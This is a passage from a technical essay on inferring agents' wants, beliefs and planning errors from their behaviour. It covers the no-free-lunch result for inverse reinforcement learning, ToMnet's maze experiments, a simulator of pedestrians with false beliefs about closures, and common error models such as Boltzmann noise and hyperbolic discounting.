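These arguments leave room for doubt. The true pair can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. If people have something like a reward function and a planner, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, so they would then contain the true pair as well and be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much, since it has a close parallel in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. They could use a degenerate alternative, with empty initial conditions and one enormous law that lists everything that happens, but they prefer simple laws, apparently with success.

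The parallel with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists separate laws from initial conditions to predict what would happen in other circumstances. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay that discusses the Occam's razor result, points out that people attribute preferences to find out what to satisfy. According to the essay, an AI that predicted human behaviour perfectly could still conclude that humans are fully rational, and it would not be wrong. No later observation would correct it, whereas an experiment can show a physicist that a proposed law is false.

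Another argument for the conjecture is that the true pair determines how far each action falls short of the best one in every state. Unless a short program can calculate all those shortfalls from the policy, the true pair has to be longer than the policy. Nobody has found such a program so far, which is weak evidence that none exists.

The conjecture remains open, and small differences in length could matter more than the word "close" suggests. In a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, so if two minus signs added ten bits, the version without them would have about 1,000 times the weight. But a different programming language could record penalties instead of rewards, and the other version would then need the minus signs. Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair remains a problem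 if the measure also counts running time, and that the other two remain problems if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. A rule that the planner and the reward must be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a hybrid that is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

An observer network trained only on actions might, for some populations of agents, learn to represent wants separately from errors because that is the simplest way to predict what the agents do. But a preference for simple solutions will not necessarily lead it to the division between wants and errors that people would endorse.

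### The simulator as a prior over planners

Armstrong and Mindermann also put their result in terms of probability. The likelihood of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p),$$

and it is undefined without $P(p)$, a prior over planners. With their deterministic planners, $P(\pi \mid R, p)$ is 1 if the planner turns $R$ into $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. The likelihood is therefore the total prior probability of all the planners that would turn this want into this behaviour. Someone who refuses to assign probabilities to planners can't say how strongly any behaviour supports any goal.

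A simulator's designer has to choose planners, because the program must run one to produce a move. The frequency with which it runs each planner is $P(p)$. (The derivation of the trained network's ideal answer uses the slightly more general $p(g,b,k)$, which lets the choice of planner depend on the goal.) Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that goal inference needs "normative assumptions" about rewards and planners, which no observation could supply. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. In a simulator, the normative assumptions are the planner code and sampling frequencies. These alone fixed the ideal answer at 80% in the example of the agents with a compulsion towards orange.

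Suppose that two designers build simulators with identical mazes and random draws. One writes sensible agents, and the other copies them but negates each agent's reward and planner. Every agent then makes the same moves in both simulators, even in mazes that the designers hold back for testing, and only the labels differ.

The change makes no difference to a network trained on moves, but a network trained on the labels gives opposite reports. When it sees an agent head for orange, it reports from one training set that the agent wants orange, and from the other that orange is what the agent most wants to avoid. Both label-trained networks can score equally well on new agents from their own simulators, because the test agents carry the same designer's labels. High accuracy on labels therefore shows that a network has learned the designer's division of behaviour into wants and errors, but it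 is no evidence that the division is right. (If one network predicts both moves and labels from shared layers, the labels may slightly change its move predictions in practice. The ideal move predictions are still identical.)

One may object that the labels of simulated agents aren't arbitrary. The first designer's program does contain a table of rewards, and changing the entry for orange makes the agent go elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win big, and think, based on his confident play, that he holds the better hand. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation, and both lead her to call. Someone who could read Alice's decision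 procedure could tell which reward function she had, provided its variables meant what their names suggested.

The labels in both simulators can therefore be true of their agents, since the simulators contain different programs. But when a network trained in one simulator is applied to a person's behaviour, there is no way to check which simulator's agents the person resembles, because nobody can yet read a table of rewards from a person's brain.

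### ToMnet's agents that pay to walk

An ordinary modelling decision can have an effect similar to negating every reward and planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues made such a decision in an experiment with the four-object maze. Their usual agents strongly preferred a single object and received a penalty of 0.01 for each move. In this experiment, 20% of the agents received a penalty of 0.5 per move. All the agents planned optimally.

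The higher move penalty changes behaviour a great deal. An agent gains at most 1 by choosing its favourite object over another, and it is penalised for each move until it reaches an object and the episode ends. At 0.01 per move, an agent will cross the whole maze for its favourite. At 0.5 per move, two extra steps cancel the largest possible gain, so the agent will take at most one extra step. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore describe the high-penalty agents as generally seeking the closest object.

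ToMnet was given between zero and five complete past episodes of an agent and then predicted its behaviour in a new maze. One episode could be enough to tell the two kinds apart. After an agent had taken a long path to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from any starting position. After an agent had taken the shortest path to a nearby green object, ToMnet predicted green with less confidence and generally expected the agent to take whatever was near. The researchers compare this with children's ability to reason about a person's costs and rewards together, and report that ToMnet learns how agents balance the two.

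Those words fit because the researchers made the dislike of walking part of the simulated agents' reward. An agent that passes up its favourite object to save three steps is getting what it wants. But a designer could have made the trait an error. Suppose an agent is penalised only 0.01 per move but plans short-sightedly. It searches outwards from its position, continues for one step after finding the first object, and then picks the best object it has found. This agent also takes the nearest object unless its favourite is at most one step further away. Its paths would be much the same as those of the agents penalised 0.5 per move, and a network like ToMnet would learn much the same predictions from them. The researchers could then have written, just as accurately, that ToMnet learns to recognise short-sightedness.

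ToMnet isn't wrong on either account, because it only predicts behaviour. The two accounts come apart once a network has to report a want, or once someone gives advice based on it. Suppose that an assistant persuades one of these agents to walk ten extra steps to its favourite object:

| Where the designer put the trait | Gain from the favourite | Cost of ten extra steps | Net effect of the advice |
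|---|---|---|---|
| In the reward (0.5 per move) | about 1 | 5 | about −4 |
| In the planner (0.01 per move, short-sighted search) | about 1 | 0.1 | about +0.9 |

The same advice, to an agent that behaves in the same way, does serious harm in one simulator and helps in the other.

### Where prediction is enough

In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem". An observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version far from solved.

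The table already specifies everything the person will do, so a system that only has to predict or imitate them needs nothing more. Christiano argues that the difficulty arises when a system has to do better than the person it learned from. It must then keep some parts of the person's behaviour and discard others, and it needs a model of the person's mistakes to decide which. As Christiano puts it, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Machine learning usually treats a more accurate model as a better one, but that standard doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour also reproduces their mistakes.

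A simulator with labels still leaves this difficulty to the designer, who must write the error model before generating the first example. After that, the task is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network has a right answer for every training example and can get steadily more accurate. Christiano doubts that writing down how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He allows that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doesn't expect them to suffice for designing a city or running a company.

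The problem can affect prediction too, because two divisions that agree in all the training mazes may disagree in a new kind of maze. If the favourite object became ten times as valuable, an agent with a penalty of 0.5 per move would go up to 19 steps out of its way for it, while the short-sighted agent would still take something nearby. An observer network that had learned to treat all nearest-object agents as one kind would make bad predictions for some of them. The theorem concerns a complete policy, which covers every such case, but a real observer never has one.

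Asking people what they want still requires an assumption about the planner, because speech is also behaviour. The complete policy includes everything a person would say in answer to any question, and a planner can produce insincere or mistaken remarks as easily as it can produce detours. Suppose someone says, "I should be exercising instead of watching television". To treat this as evidence that their behaviour departs from their wants, an observer has to assume that people are usually honest and know their own minds, at least on certain subjects. This assumption is reasonable, and many simulators could include it.

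### Narrowing the answer with further assumptions

The theorem allows any planner. Most methods allow only a few, which leaves much less ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the remaining ambiguity exactly for three standard planners: an optimal one, the Boltzmann-rational one, and one that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. For each, it gives the full set of reward functions that would produce the same policy.

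They found that this remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as one uses the inferred reward in the environment where the observer learned it, but it may do harm in a new environment. For example, an optimal agent that walks to an orange object in the north-east corner may want orange or may want the corner, and the difference doesn't matter until someone moves the object. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that an observer can reduce the ambiguity by combining several environments. ToMnet's random mazes help in this way to separate a preference for a colour from a preference for a corner. They do less to separate a dislike of walking from short-sightedness, because both lead the agent to the nearest object in nearly every layout.

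The restriction also has to be correct. Skalse and Abate show that the standard planners tolerate some kinds of error in the observer's assumptions but are highly sensitive to others. Even a slightly wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, an agent might be indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward 100 steps later. An observer that assumes each step of delay multiplies value by 0.99 would infer that the later reward is worth 2.7, while one that assumes 0.95 would infer 169. A network trained on simulated agents with a single discount factor would make the same mistake about anyone whose discount factor differed from theirs, and nothing in its training would lead it to report the error.

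Knowing the planner exactly may still not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) took up more realistic kinds of impatience in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$. Skalse and Abate illustrate the consequences with a gym. With $k = 1$, buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. Before buying, the agent values the whole plan at

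$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which is better than the 0 it would get by going home. Once it has the membership, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and going home is still worth 0. An agent that didn't foresee its change of mind would buy the membership and then go home.

Suppose an agent pays for a gym membership and then goes home without exercising, and going home is worth 0. An observer that allows only optimal planners with exponential discounting can explain this only by inferring that the membership itself is worth having. The designer of a simulator with hyperbolic agents could instead label the agent as wanting the benefits of exercise. But it isn't obvious what good advice to this agent would be, since it ranks the same actions differently before and after the purchase. Skalse and Abate point out that exponential discounting is the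 only kind that never produces such reversals, so with any other kind the modeller has to decide what counts as the best policy.

Their main result is that observing an agent with non-exponential discounting generally can't reveal enough about its reward to identify the correct optimal policy. This holds for every algorithm and any amount of data, and it also applies to planners that ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps. The result is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because the observer knows how the agent plans and can rule out many rewards. But it shows that a designer who got the planner exactly right would still decide part of the answer by setting the proportions, in the simulated population, of the rewards that produce the same behaviour.

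Another option is to learn the planner from tasks in which the agent's reward is already known, and then use that planner to infer wants elsewhere. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes learning the planner from data from adding psychological detail to it by hand. Shah and colleagues tested the learning approach in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate's summary, met significant practical challenges. A researcher might pay volunteers for each point they score in a game, record how they fall short of the best play, and give the simulated agents the same weaknesses. This would base the error styles on evidence, but it would also assume that the volunteers wanted the money, rather than a quick finish or the researcher's approval, and that they make the same kinds of mistake when they choose a job or a house.

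## Choosing what the agents can want and what they believe

After deciding which traits count as wants, a designer must still choose what the simulated agents want and what they believe about their surroundings. These choices can change an observer network's output even if every agent plans perfectly.

### Agents with one dominant want

In ToMnet's four-object maze, each agent's rewards for the objects added up to one. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.01$, the same setting that gave some of their random agents such rigid habits. About 87% of agents drawn this way have more than 99% of their reward on a single object. Only about 0.6% have a second-favourite object whose reward is within 0.1 of the favourite's, compared with 27% under $\alpha = 1$, which makes every division of the reward equally likely.

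An agent that values orange at 0.55 and blue at 0.45 is therefore very unusual in this population. Each move reduces its reward by 0.01, so it will walk up to ten extra steps for orange, but it takes blue if orange is more than ten steps further away. Suppose a network's only data on this agent is one walk to orange, in a maze where all four objects are equally far away. A network trained on the agents' rewards should ideally estimate that orange has about 98% of the total value, which is the favourite's average share in the population. A network trained on behaviour, such as ToMnet, should predict that the agent will choose orange next time, almost regardless of distance.

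Further observation doesn't always correct the mistake. Suppose the agent with mixed wants is observed by the version of the network whose population included 20% of agents with a penalty of 0.5 per move. The agent takes orange when blue is five steps further away, and blue when orange is five steps further away, with green and pink further still both times. An agent with a penalty of only 0.01 per move would do this only if it valued orange and blue almost equally and above everything else, and only about 0.04% of the population fits that description. Agents with the 0.5 penalty are about 500 times as common. The ideal network therefore treats this agent as one that dislikes walking, and predicts that it will take green whenever green is nearest, although the agent has no interest in green. Seeing it walk past a nearby green object once would correct the error, but only some mazes create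 that situation.

### Agents that cannot show a preference

Some behaviour reveals nothing about what an agent wants. In one of ToMnet's test mazes, walls shut the agent in with only the blue object. Although the network had evidence that the agent preferred pink, it predicted that the agent would take blue, because reaching any object ends the episode and avoids further penalties. An observer that accounted for this would learn nothing about the agent's preferences from that choice.

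Rabinowitz and colleagues also included blind agents, which could not see the maze and received only their own last action and reward. These agents walked until they hit a wall and then turned. The researchers gave ToMnet an information bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information in its description of each agent. Each description was a bell curve that departed from a standard shape only if the evidence justified the penalty. The curves for sighted agents moved to four separate places, one for each favourite object, while the part of the description that recorded the favourite kept its standard shape for blind agents.

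This is the correct response because of how the researchers made the population. They trained agents to prefer one object and produced the other preferences by swapping the objects in what a trained agent saw. Swapping objects makes no difference to an agent that sees none, so blind agents with four different nominal favourites would all behave alike. A network trained to reproduce their labels would ideally give each object 25%, because the four favourites are equally common. If the designer had labelled 70% of the blind agents as wanting blue, the ideal answer for every blind agent would be 70% blue. A user who saw only that number could easily mistake it for something the network had learned from watching the agent.

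### Letting a program choose the goals

The goals can also come from a program. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) trains simulated robots without rewards or demonstrations. A robot repeatedly picks a goal state, such as a position in a maze, tries to reach it and stores the attempt. A second network learns to infer the goal from each attempt, using the same log loss that leads to Bayes' rule, so its simulated population consists of the robot's own attempts. After training, the robot sees one expert demonstration, infers the expert's goal and goes there itself.

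A network trained on many attempts at known goals can learn that agents pursuing hard goals often spend most of their time somewhere other than the goal. This is an advantage over guessing a goal from where an agent spends its time. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to leave a room but has only a 50% chance of succeeding at each try. If each later step counts half as much as the one before, the agent's weighted time is two-thirds in the room and one-third outside. They prove that forward-backward representations, an earlier method that infers rewards from time spent in each state, would identify staying in the room as the agent's goal.

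The result still depends on which goals the robot practises. Wantlin and colleagues compared two ways of choosing them. With GoalKDE, the robot picks the stored state that lies in the least visited region. The alternative is to practise on goals drawn from the same distribution as the test goals, which a designer would rarely know in advance. They measured how much of the expert's reward the robot obtained by imitation after practising. For a simple two-jointed arm, GoalKDE came close to the expert. For a four-legged robot and for an arm that pushes an object, it did worse than practice on the test goals. In mazes, GoalKDE kept up its performance as the mazes grew, while practice on the test goals failed.

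These scores depend on both inferring the goal and reaching it. To separate the two skills, the researchers told the robots the true goal. They attribute most of the pushing arm's shortfall to faulty goal inference. They think the four-legged robot's shortfall probably came from the difference between the goals it practised and the goals in the test. The evidence is limited because they trained each kind of policy from only one random seed, but it suggests that copying the expected distribution of goals isn't always the best way to choose goals for simulated agents.

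Wantlin and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the expert's intent if the expert's goals and the model's goals have the same prior $p(g)$. GoalKDE departs from that assumption by design. It favours rare states, so a network trained with it learns a prior in which unusual goals are common.

The definition of a goal sets the support of the prior. If a goal is a position on the ground, a robot's jump can only be interpreted as an attempt to reach the place where it landed. To imitate experts that ran forward, jumped and flipped, Wantlin and colleagues had to add height and velocity to the definition. They acknowledge that some rewards don't amount to reaching a state, and suggest sequences of smaller goals or descriptions in language as possible extensions. A designer has to anticipate goals like jumping, because no amount of training on positions will enable a network to infer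 them.

### Wanting something else or not knowing

An agent that passes up an object may not want it, or may not know that it is there. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), volunteers saw an agent's route and explained it in writing, without being told the agent's preferences or whether its beliefs were accurate. The researchers sorted the explanations into four categories and compared them with the inferences of an explicit Bayesian model. People and model agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and preferences above inconsistency over time, which is an error style. A simulator whose agents always know everything leaves out false beliefs, one of the explanations that people found most plausible.

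Inverse planning can treat goals and beliefs together. As *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes the standard approach, the observer needs a policy $\pi(a \mid g, b)$ that gives the agent's actions for each goal $g$ and belief $b$, and a rule for how the belief changes as the agent sees more. For beliefs $b_1, \dots, b_t$ that start from $b_0$, this gives

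$$P(g, b_{1:t} \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(b_i \mid b_{i-1}, s_i)\, \pi(a_i \mid g, b_i).$$

A simulator contains all of these factors, whether or not anyone writes them down. The belief rule $P(b_i \mid b_{i-1}, s_i)$ is easy to overlook, but it determines whether repeated observation can distinguish ignorance from a lack of interest. In the earlier example, agents that wanted blue had a fresh one-in-five chance in each maze of wrongly thinking that a wall blocked their way, and the probability that an agent wanted orange rose from 83% after one walk to orange to 99% after three. If instead an agent that is wrong once is wrong in every maze, it behaves exactly like one that never wanted blue, so the probability stays at 83% however many walks the network is given.

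### Object swaps in ToMnet's maze

In ToMnet's false-belief experiments, the agents' beliefs came from what they could see and remember. Rabinowitz and colleagues added a fifth object, a subgoal, to the maze. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the subgoal first and another 1 for then reaching its favourite among the other four objects. It saw only a 5-by-5 window around itself but could remember what it had passed. When it stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. If they swapped outside the window, the agent's next move stayed the same, as expected if it still believed the objects were where it had last seen them. The agents had learned to act by trial and error in mazes with such swaps, so they also learned to correct their course over a longer period.

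ToMnet trained on 40 of these agents, with four past episodes of each, and the researchers tested it on 40 others. Unlike the agents, the network received a view of the whole maze, including every swap. The test adapted the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which a child watches one person leave an object and another person move it, then judges where the first person will look for it. In the maze version, an agent saw its favourite blue object and then had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal. If a swap was within two squares of the agent, the agent became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position. If the swap was further away, the agent turned back as before. ToMnet predicted both patterns.

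In ordinary mazes, ToMnet again predicted that nearby swaps would change an agent's next move more than distant ones. But it did not learn a sharp limit at the edge of the window, and it somewhat overestimated the influence of distant swaps. When the population included agents with windows of different sizes, ToMnet had to infer from an agent's past behaviour how far it could see. It easily recognised blind agents and those with a 3-by-3 window but barely distinguished 7-by-7 windows from 9-by-9 ones, either because those agents behaved too similarly or because telling them apart hardly improved its predictions.

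Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised that these patterns appeared even when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps. They used the same agents, which had trained in mazes with swaps, but recorded them in mazes where the objects stayed put. In such a maze, an agent may not know what is in a corner it hasn't visited, but any object it has seen is still where it saw it. So if an agent has seen its favourite object, the rule "it goes to where the object is" makes the same prediction as the rule "it goes to where it last saw the object". After a swap, ToMnet's predictions fitted the second rule better.

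The no-swap data did not directly favour that rule over the other, but it did contain a hint. Agents that had not yet found their favourite had to search for it, and a rule based on what the agent has seen covers searching as well as returning. ToMnet may also have learned something simpler, such as that distant parts of the maze rarely affect an agent's next move, which would produce similar curves without representing a remembered position. Either way, the swaps lay outside the support of the training data, where the Bayesian argument gives no prediction, and the network happened to learn a solution that was roughly right. This counts in favour of learned observers, though a designer could not have relied on it beforehand.

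In the experiment with belief labels, the agents also stated where they thought each object was, choosing among the 121 squares of the maze or "absent". ToMnet learned to predict these statements from behaviour, and correctly predicted that agents with small windows would hold false beliefs more often. The statements drew on the same memory as the agents' moves but did not influence the moves, so the belief an agent stated could in principle differ from the information it acted on.

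### Pedestrians with false beliefs about closures

Doering and colleagues made belief a direct cause of behaviour. Their map has 24 places, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Every pedestrian has fixed preferences among the categories and among the places in each category. The researchers drew these preferences from distributions for five characters, such as a studious science student and a sociable athlete. On average, the student devotes 48% of journeys to study, and the athlete devotes 37% to socialising.

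A pedestrian's beliefs are a list that marks each place open or closed, and every "closed" is a false belief. Training uses only eight such lists, in equal numbers:

| Set of beliefs | Places wrongly believed closed |
|---|---|
| B0 | None |
| B1 | Three for study |
| B2 | Three for food |
| B3 | Three for exercise |
| B4 | Three for socialising |
| B5 | Two for study, two for food |
| B6 | Three for exercise, two for socialising |
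| B7 | Three for classes, two for study |

For each journey, the simulator first picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences. It then removes the places the pedestrian believes are closed, picks one of the rest with probability proportional to how much the pedestrian likes it, and chooses a near-shortest route. If a pedestrian believed all four places in a category were closed, the simulator would pick another category, but this doesn't happen with any of the eight lists.

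In these training data, a false belief therefore never changes what kind of place a pedestrian visits. Someone who thinks three of the four gyms are closed goes to the fourth and exercises as often as before. This makes the network's task much easier, because pedestrians choose a category based only on their preferences, and their beliefs affect only which place they choose within it. A real person who thinks the usual gym is closed might stay at home, and a network trained on these pedestrians would tend to infer a preference for home.

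The network is also trained on only eight lists, out of about 16.8 million possible ways to mark 24 places open or closed. The same three gyms are always open together or closed together, so the ideal network treats evidence that a pedestrian thinks one is closed as equally strong evidence about the other two. Nine places, including all four homes, are marked open in all eight lists, so the ideal network outputs "open" for them whatever the pedestrian does. One of the two extra lists that Doering and colleagues kept for testing marks two of those nine places closed.

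How common each list is affects what the network should infer from a single journey. Suppose an observer knows that a pedestrian divides food trips among four cafés in the proportions 50, 25, 15 and 10, and sees the pedestrian go to the least favoured one. This choice was certain under B2, in which the pedestrian believes the other three are closed. It had a 40% chance under B5, in which the pedestrian believes the two favourites are closed, and a 10% chance under each of the other six lists. Since all eight lists are equally common, the ideal probability that the pedestrian believes the favourite café is closed is 70%. If instead 93% of pedestrians had no false beliefs and each of the other seven lists made up 1%, the probability would be only 12.5%, and the best explanation would be that people sometimes go to their fourth choice.

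In seven-eighths of this simulator's journeys, the pedestrian is wrong about at least three places. Doering and colleagues describe false beliefs as exceptional, which is accurate for any single place, since only 13.5% of the entries are "closed".

### Assumptions that separate beliefs from preferences

To detect a false belief, the network compares ten of a pedestrian's earlier journeys, chosen at random, with five recent ones. If someone used to visit a café often and has recently stopped, the network can treat this as a sign that the person thinks it is closed. Doering and colleagues point out that a human observer would reason the same way. The inference works because preferences in the simulator never change.

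What we infer about an agent depends on which wants and beliefs the simulated population includes. Suppose a pedestrian goes to a certain café on 40% of journeys when it seems open, but hasn't gone on any of the last five. This would happen by chance 7.8% of the time. If 13.5% of pedestrians believe the café is closed, the probability that this one does is 67%. If another 13.5% have instead grown tired of the café, the two explanations are equally likely, at 41% each, and further absences can't tell them apart.

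Doering and colleagues state several other assumptions. The space of mental states is fixed and known in advance, so the model still assigns one of the 24 destinations to a person who walks only for the fresh air. Beliefs do not change during a journey. The random influences on preferences, destinations and routes are independent, with no hidden common causes, so inferences about preferences and beliefs affect each other only through the destinations people choose.

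The assumption that beliefs are independent of preferences is probably the hardest of these to accept outside the simulator. People usually know the opening hours of places they like and rarely check whether a café they dislike is open. In a population with this pattern, a person who avoids a place they used to love would be less likely to be mistaken about its hours, and the network would have to give other explanations more weight. The researchers acknowledge that if behaviour doesn't arise from beliefs, desires and intentions in the assumed way, the quantities the network outputs are not well defined.

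They also suggest how a study of real people might replace the labels. Visited destinations could stand in for desires, but a place that someone avoided because they wrongly thought it was closed would count as one they didn't want to visit, unless other evidence about their beliefs corrected this. For beliefs, a study could look for people who change their route only after a public announcement that a service is disrupted. This idea is promising because the time of the announcement is known independently of anyone's preferences.

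### Predicting the destination

With the whole path visible, the network identified the right destination 55.6% of the time, against 93.1% for explicit inverse planning, but most of this gap has little to do with wants or beliefs. The last point of the complete path is the destination, so reading off that point would always give the right answer. Inverse planning adds up the evidence from each step, which leaves only one likely destination by the end. The network averages over all the steps, which dilutes the last one, and it receives no signal that the journey is over. Its accuracy even falls slightly, from 58.5% to 55.6%, when the last tenth of the path is added.

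The comparison is more informative halfway along the path, where the prior over destinations matters more. On new journeys by the training agents, the network had a small lead there (36.3% against 34.8%), which Doering and colleagues attribute to its learned prior. On pedestrians from outside the training set, inverse planning was ahead, 40.4% to 36.1%. The prior used in inverse planning consisted of each pedestrian's own past visits, with a small allowance for places not yet visited, so it didn't depend on the 15 training agents.

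Inverse planning had no variable for beliefs in this comparison. Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the part that estimates beliefs, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full network's. A version without preferences did much worse. The agents believed few places were closed, and the path itself pointed towards the destination, so beliefs added little to the prediction. Good predictions of where people go are therefore weak evidence that a network estimates their beliefs correctly.

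A direct test supports this. Halfway through journeys, the researchers changed the network's estimate of the pedestrian's beliefs so that the actual destination counted as believed closed. In the simulator, nobody walks to a place they believe is closed, so the probability of that destination should have fallen to zero. The network lowered it by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for the training agents and 2.4 points for new ones. After the researchers allowed for repeated journeys by the same pedestrian, only the drop for new agents was clearly distinguishable from chance. One plausible reason is that the part of the network that predicts destinations was trained on the network's own unreliable estimates of belief, and so learned to give them little weight.

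### Making false beliefs more common

A network that guesses "open" for every entry in the belief lists is right 86.5% of the time, even though it ignores false beliefs. The trained network was right only 76.1% of the time, but it found some of the closures. Doering and colleagues therefore use the F1 score for closed entries, which combines the share of real closures that the network finds with the share of its reported closures that are real. Guessing "open" everywhere gives an F1 of zero.

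The researchers had also made mistakes on closed entries count five times as much in training. This changes the network's prior in much the same way as putting more false beliefs into the simulator. If the true probability of a closure, given what the network has seen, is $p$, the weighted loss is lowest when the network reports

$$q = \frac{5p}{5p + (1 - p)}.$$

For an average place with no evidence about the pedestrian, $p$ is 13.5% and the ideal report is 44%. A user who reads the output as a probability would greatly overestimate how common false beliefs are in the simulator. The user can recover $p$ by reversing the formula, but only if they know the weight.

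To test whether the rarity of closures was limiting the network's performance, Doering and colleagues built a second version of the simulator. It kept the original eight lists and added four with six to eight closures and four with 11 or 12. They trained and tested a network on this denser mixture. The table compares the two versions and includes the score expected from uninformed guessing.

| Measure on journeys by the training agents | Sparse false beliefs | Dense false beliefs |
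|---|---|---|
| Share of entries that are closed | 0.135 | 0.298 |
| Network's F1 for closed entries | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| F1 from guessing "closed" everywhere | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Network's precision-recall area | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Precision-recall area from random ranking | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Effect of setting all beliefs to open (KL) | 0.024 | 0.054 |
| Effect of shuffling beliefs between journeys (KL) | 0.002 | 0.012 |

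Doering and colleagues conclude from the higher F1 that the network did poorly in the sparse version largely because closures were rare. The rise alone doesn't establish this, because guessing "closed" everywhere also scores much better when closures are common. The network's lead over that guess shrinks from 0.15 in the sparse version to 0.06 in the dense one. The precision-recall area, which measures how well the network ranks closed entries above open ones, exceeds the score for random ranking by about 0.16 in both versions. Testing both networks on the same journeys would have given a clearer answer, since the dense version still contains the original eight lists.

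The last two rows of the table come from changing the network's belief estimates halfway along the path and measuring how far its predicted destinations move. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.024 is comparable to moving a probability from 50% to 61%, and 0.054 to moving it from 50% to 66%. The larger effect could mean that the second network relies more on beliefs, or it could reflect a change in the test data. An average journey now had about 7.2 closures to undo instead of 3.3, so the predictions might have moved further even if the network used beliefs in the same way.

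Shuffling gives slightly better evidence that the dense training helped. It exchanges belief estimates between journeys, so it has little effect if the network's estimates are much the same for everyone. In the sparse version, shuffling had about a twelfth of the effect of setting all beliefs to open, and in the dense version it had more than a fifth. The dense version's belief estimates therefore seem to have affected individual predictions more, although the pedestrians' real beliefs also varied more in that version.

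## Choosing how the agents err

Besides a goal and beliefs, each simulated agent needs a planner, which determines the mistakes it makes. A designer can leave mistakes out, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did in their basic four-object maze, or build in one or more kinds of error. The observer network then learns to allow only for the kinds of mistakes these agents make.

### The usual error styles

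Most error styles are small changes to one formula. A perfect planner gives each position $s$ the value

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

Here $P$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to position $s'$, $r$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This formula, the Bellman equation, values a position by the best action available there, counting the immediate reward and what the agent can expect afterwards. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) builds a catalogue of error styles by altering the equation's parts one at a time.

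Boltzmann noise makes an agent favor better actions instead of always choosing the best one. With $\beta = 1$, an agent choosing between objects worth 1 and 0 takes the better one 73% of the time. If the objects are worth 10 and 0, it errs about once in 22,000 choices. This agent therefore makes most of its mistakes when its options differ little in value.

An agent with a planning horizon of four steps ignores an object five steps away, however valuable it is. Lowering $\gamma$ also makes an agent short-sighted, but more gradually. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an object worth 10 that is five steps away still counts for 0.31.

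Hyperbolic discounting, with its weight of $1/(1+kt)$, produces changes of mind like the one in the gym example. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulate two kinds of hyperbolic agent. A naive agent, like the one that buys a membership and goes home, doesn't foresee its change of mind. A sophisticated agent plans around the change, for instance by taking a longer route that avoids a temptation. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, which keeps to the preferences it had at the start. They prove that all three are optimal agents if discounting is exponential, so the designer has to choose between them only when it isn't.

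Overconfidence and underconfidence distort an agent's estimate of what its actions will do. Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power $n$ and rescale the results to add up to one. If an icy square is safe 90% of the time, an overconfident agent with $n = 2$ believes it is safe 98.8% of the time, and an underconfident agent with $n = 0.5$ believes it is safe 75% of the time. Optimism instead shifts probability towards good outcomes, whether or not they are likely. An optimist may buy a lottery ticket that an overconfident agent turns down, because the overconfident agent is even surer of losing than it should be.

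Another change in the catalogue makes losses weigh more than equal gains. Chan and colleagues note that this is equivalent to planning perfectly for a different reward. A designer can therefore simulate loss aversion either as an error or as part of the agent's reward, like the dislike of walking in ToMnet's maze.

### One walk and seven planners

Changing how the simulated agents err can reverse what an observer concludes from a single walk. In this example, an agent can reach a blue object by two corridors. The first runs east from the agent's starting square and takes eight moves. Three moves along it, there is a side passage with an orange object one step in. The second corridor takes nine moves and avoids the orange object. On either route, the last step to blue crosses ice, with a 10% chance that the agent falls into a hole and gets nothing. Moves carry no penalty, and the episode ends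 when the agent takes an object.

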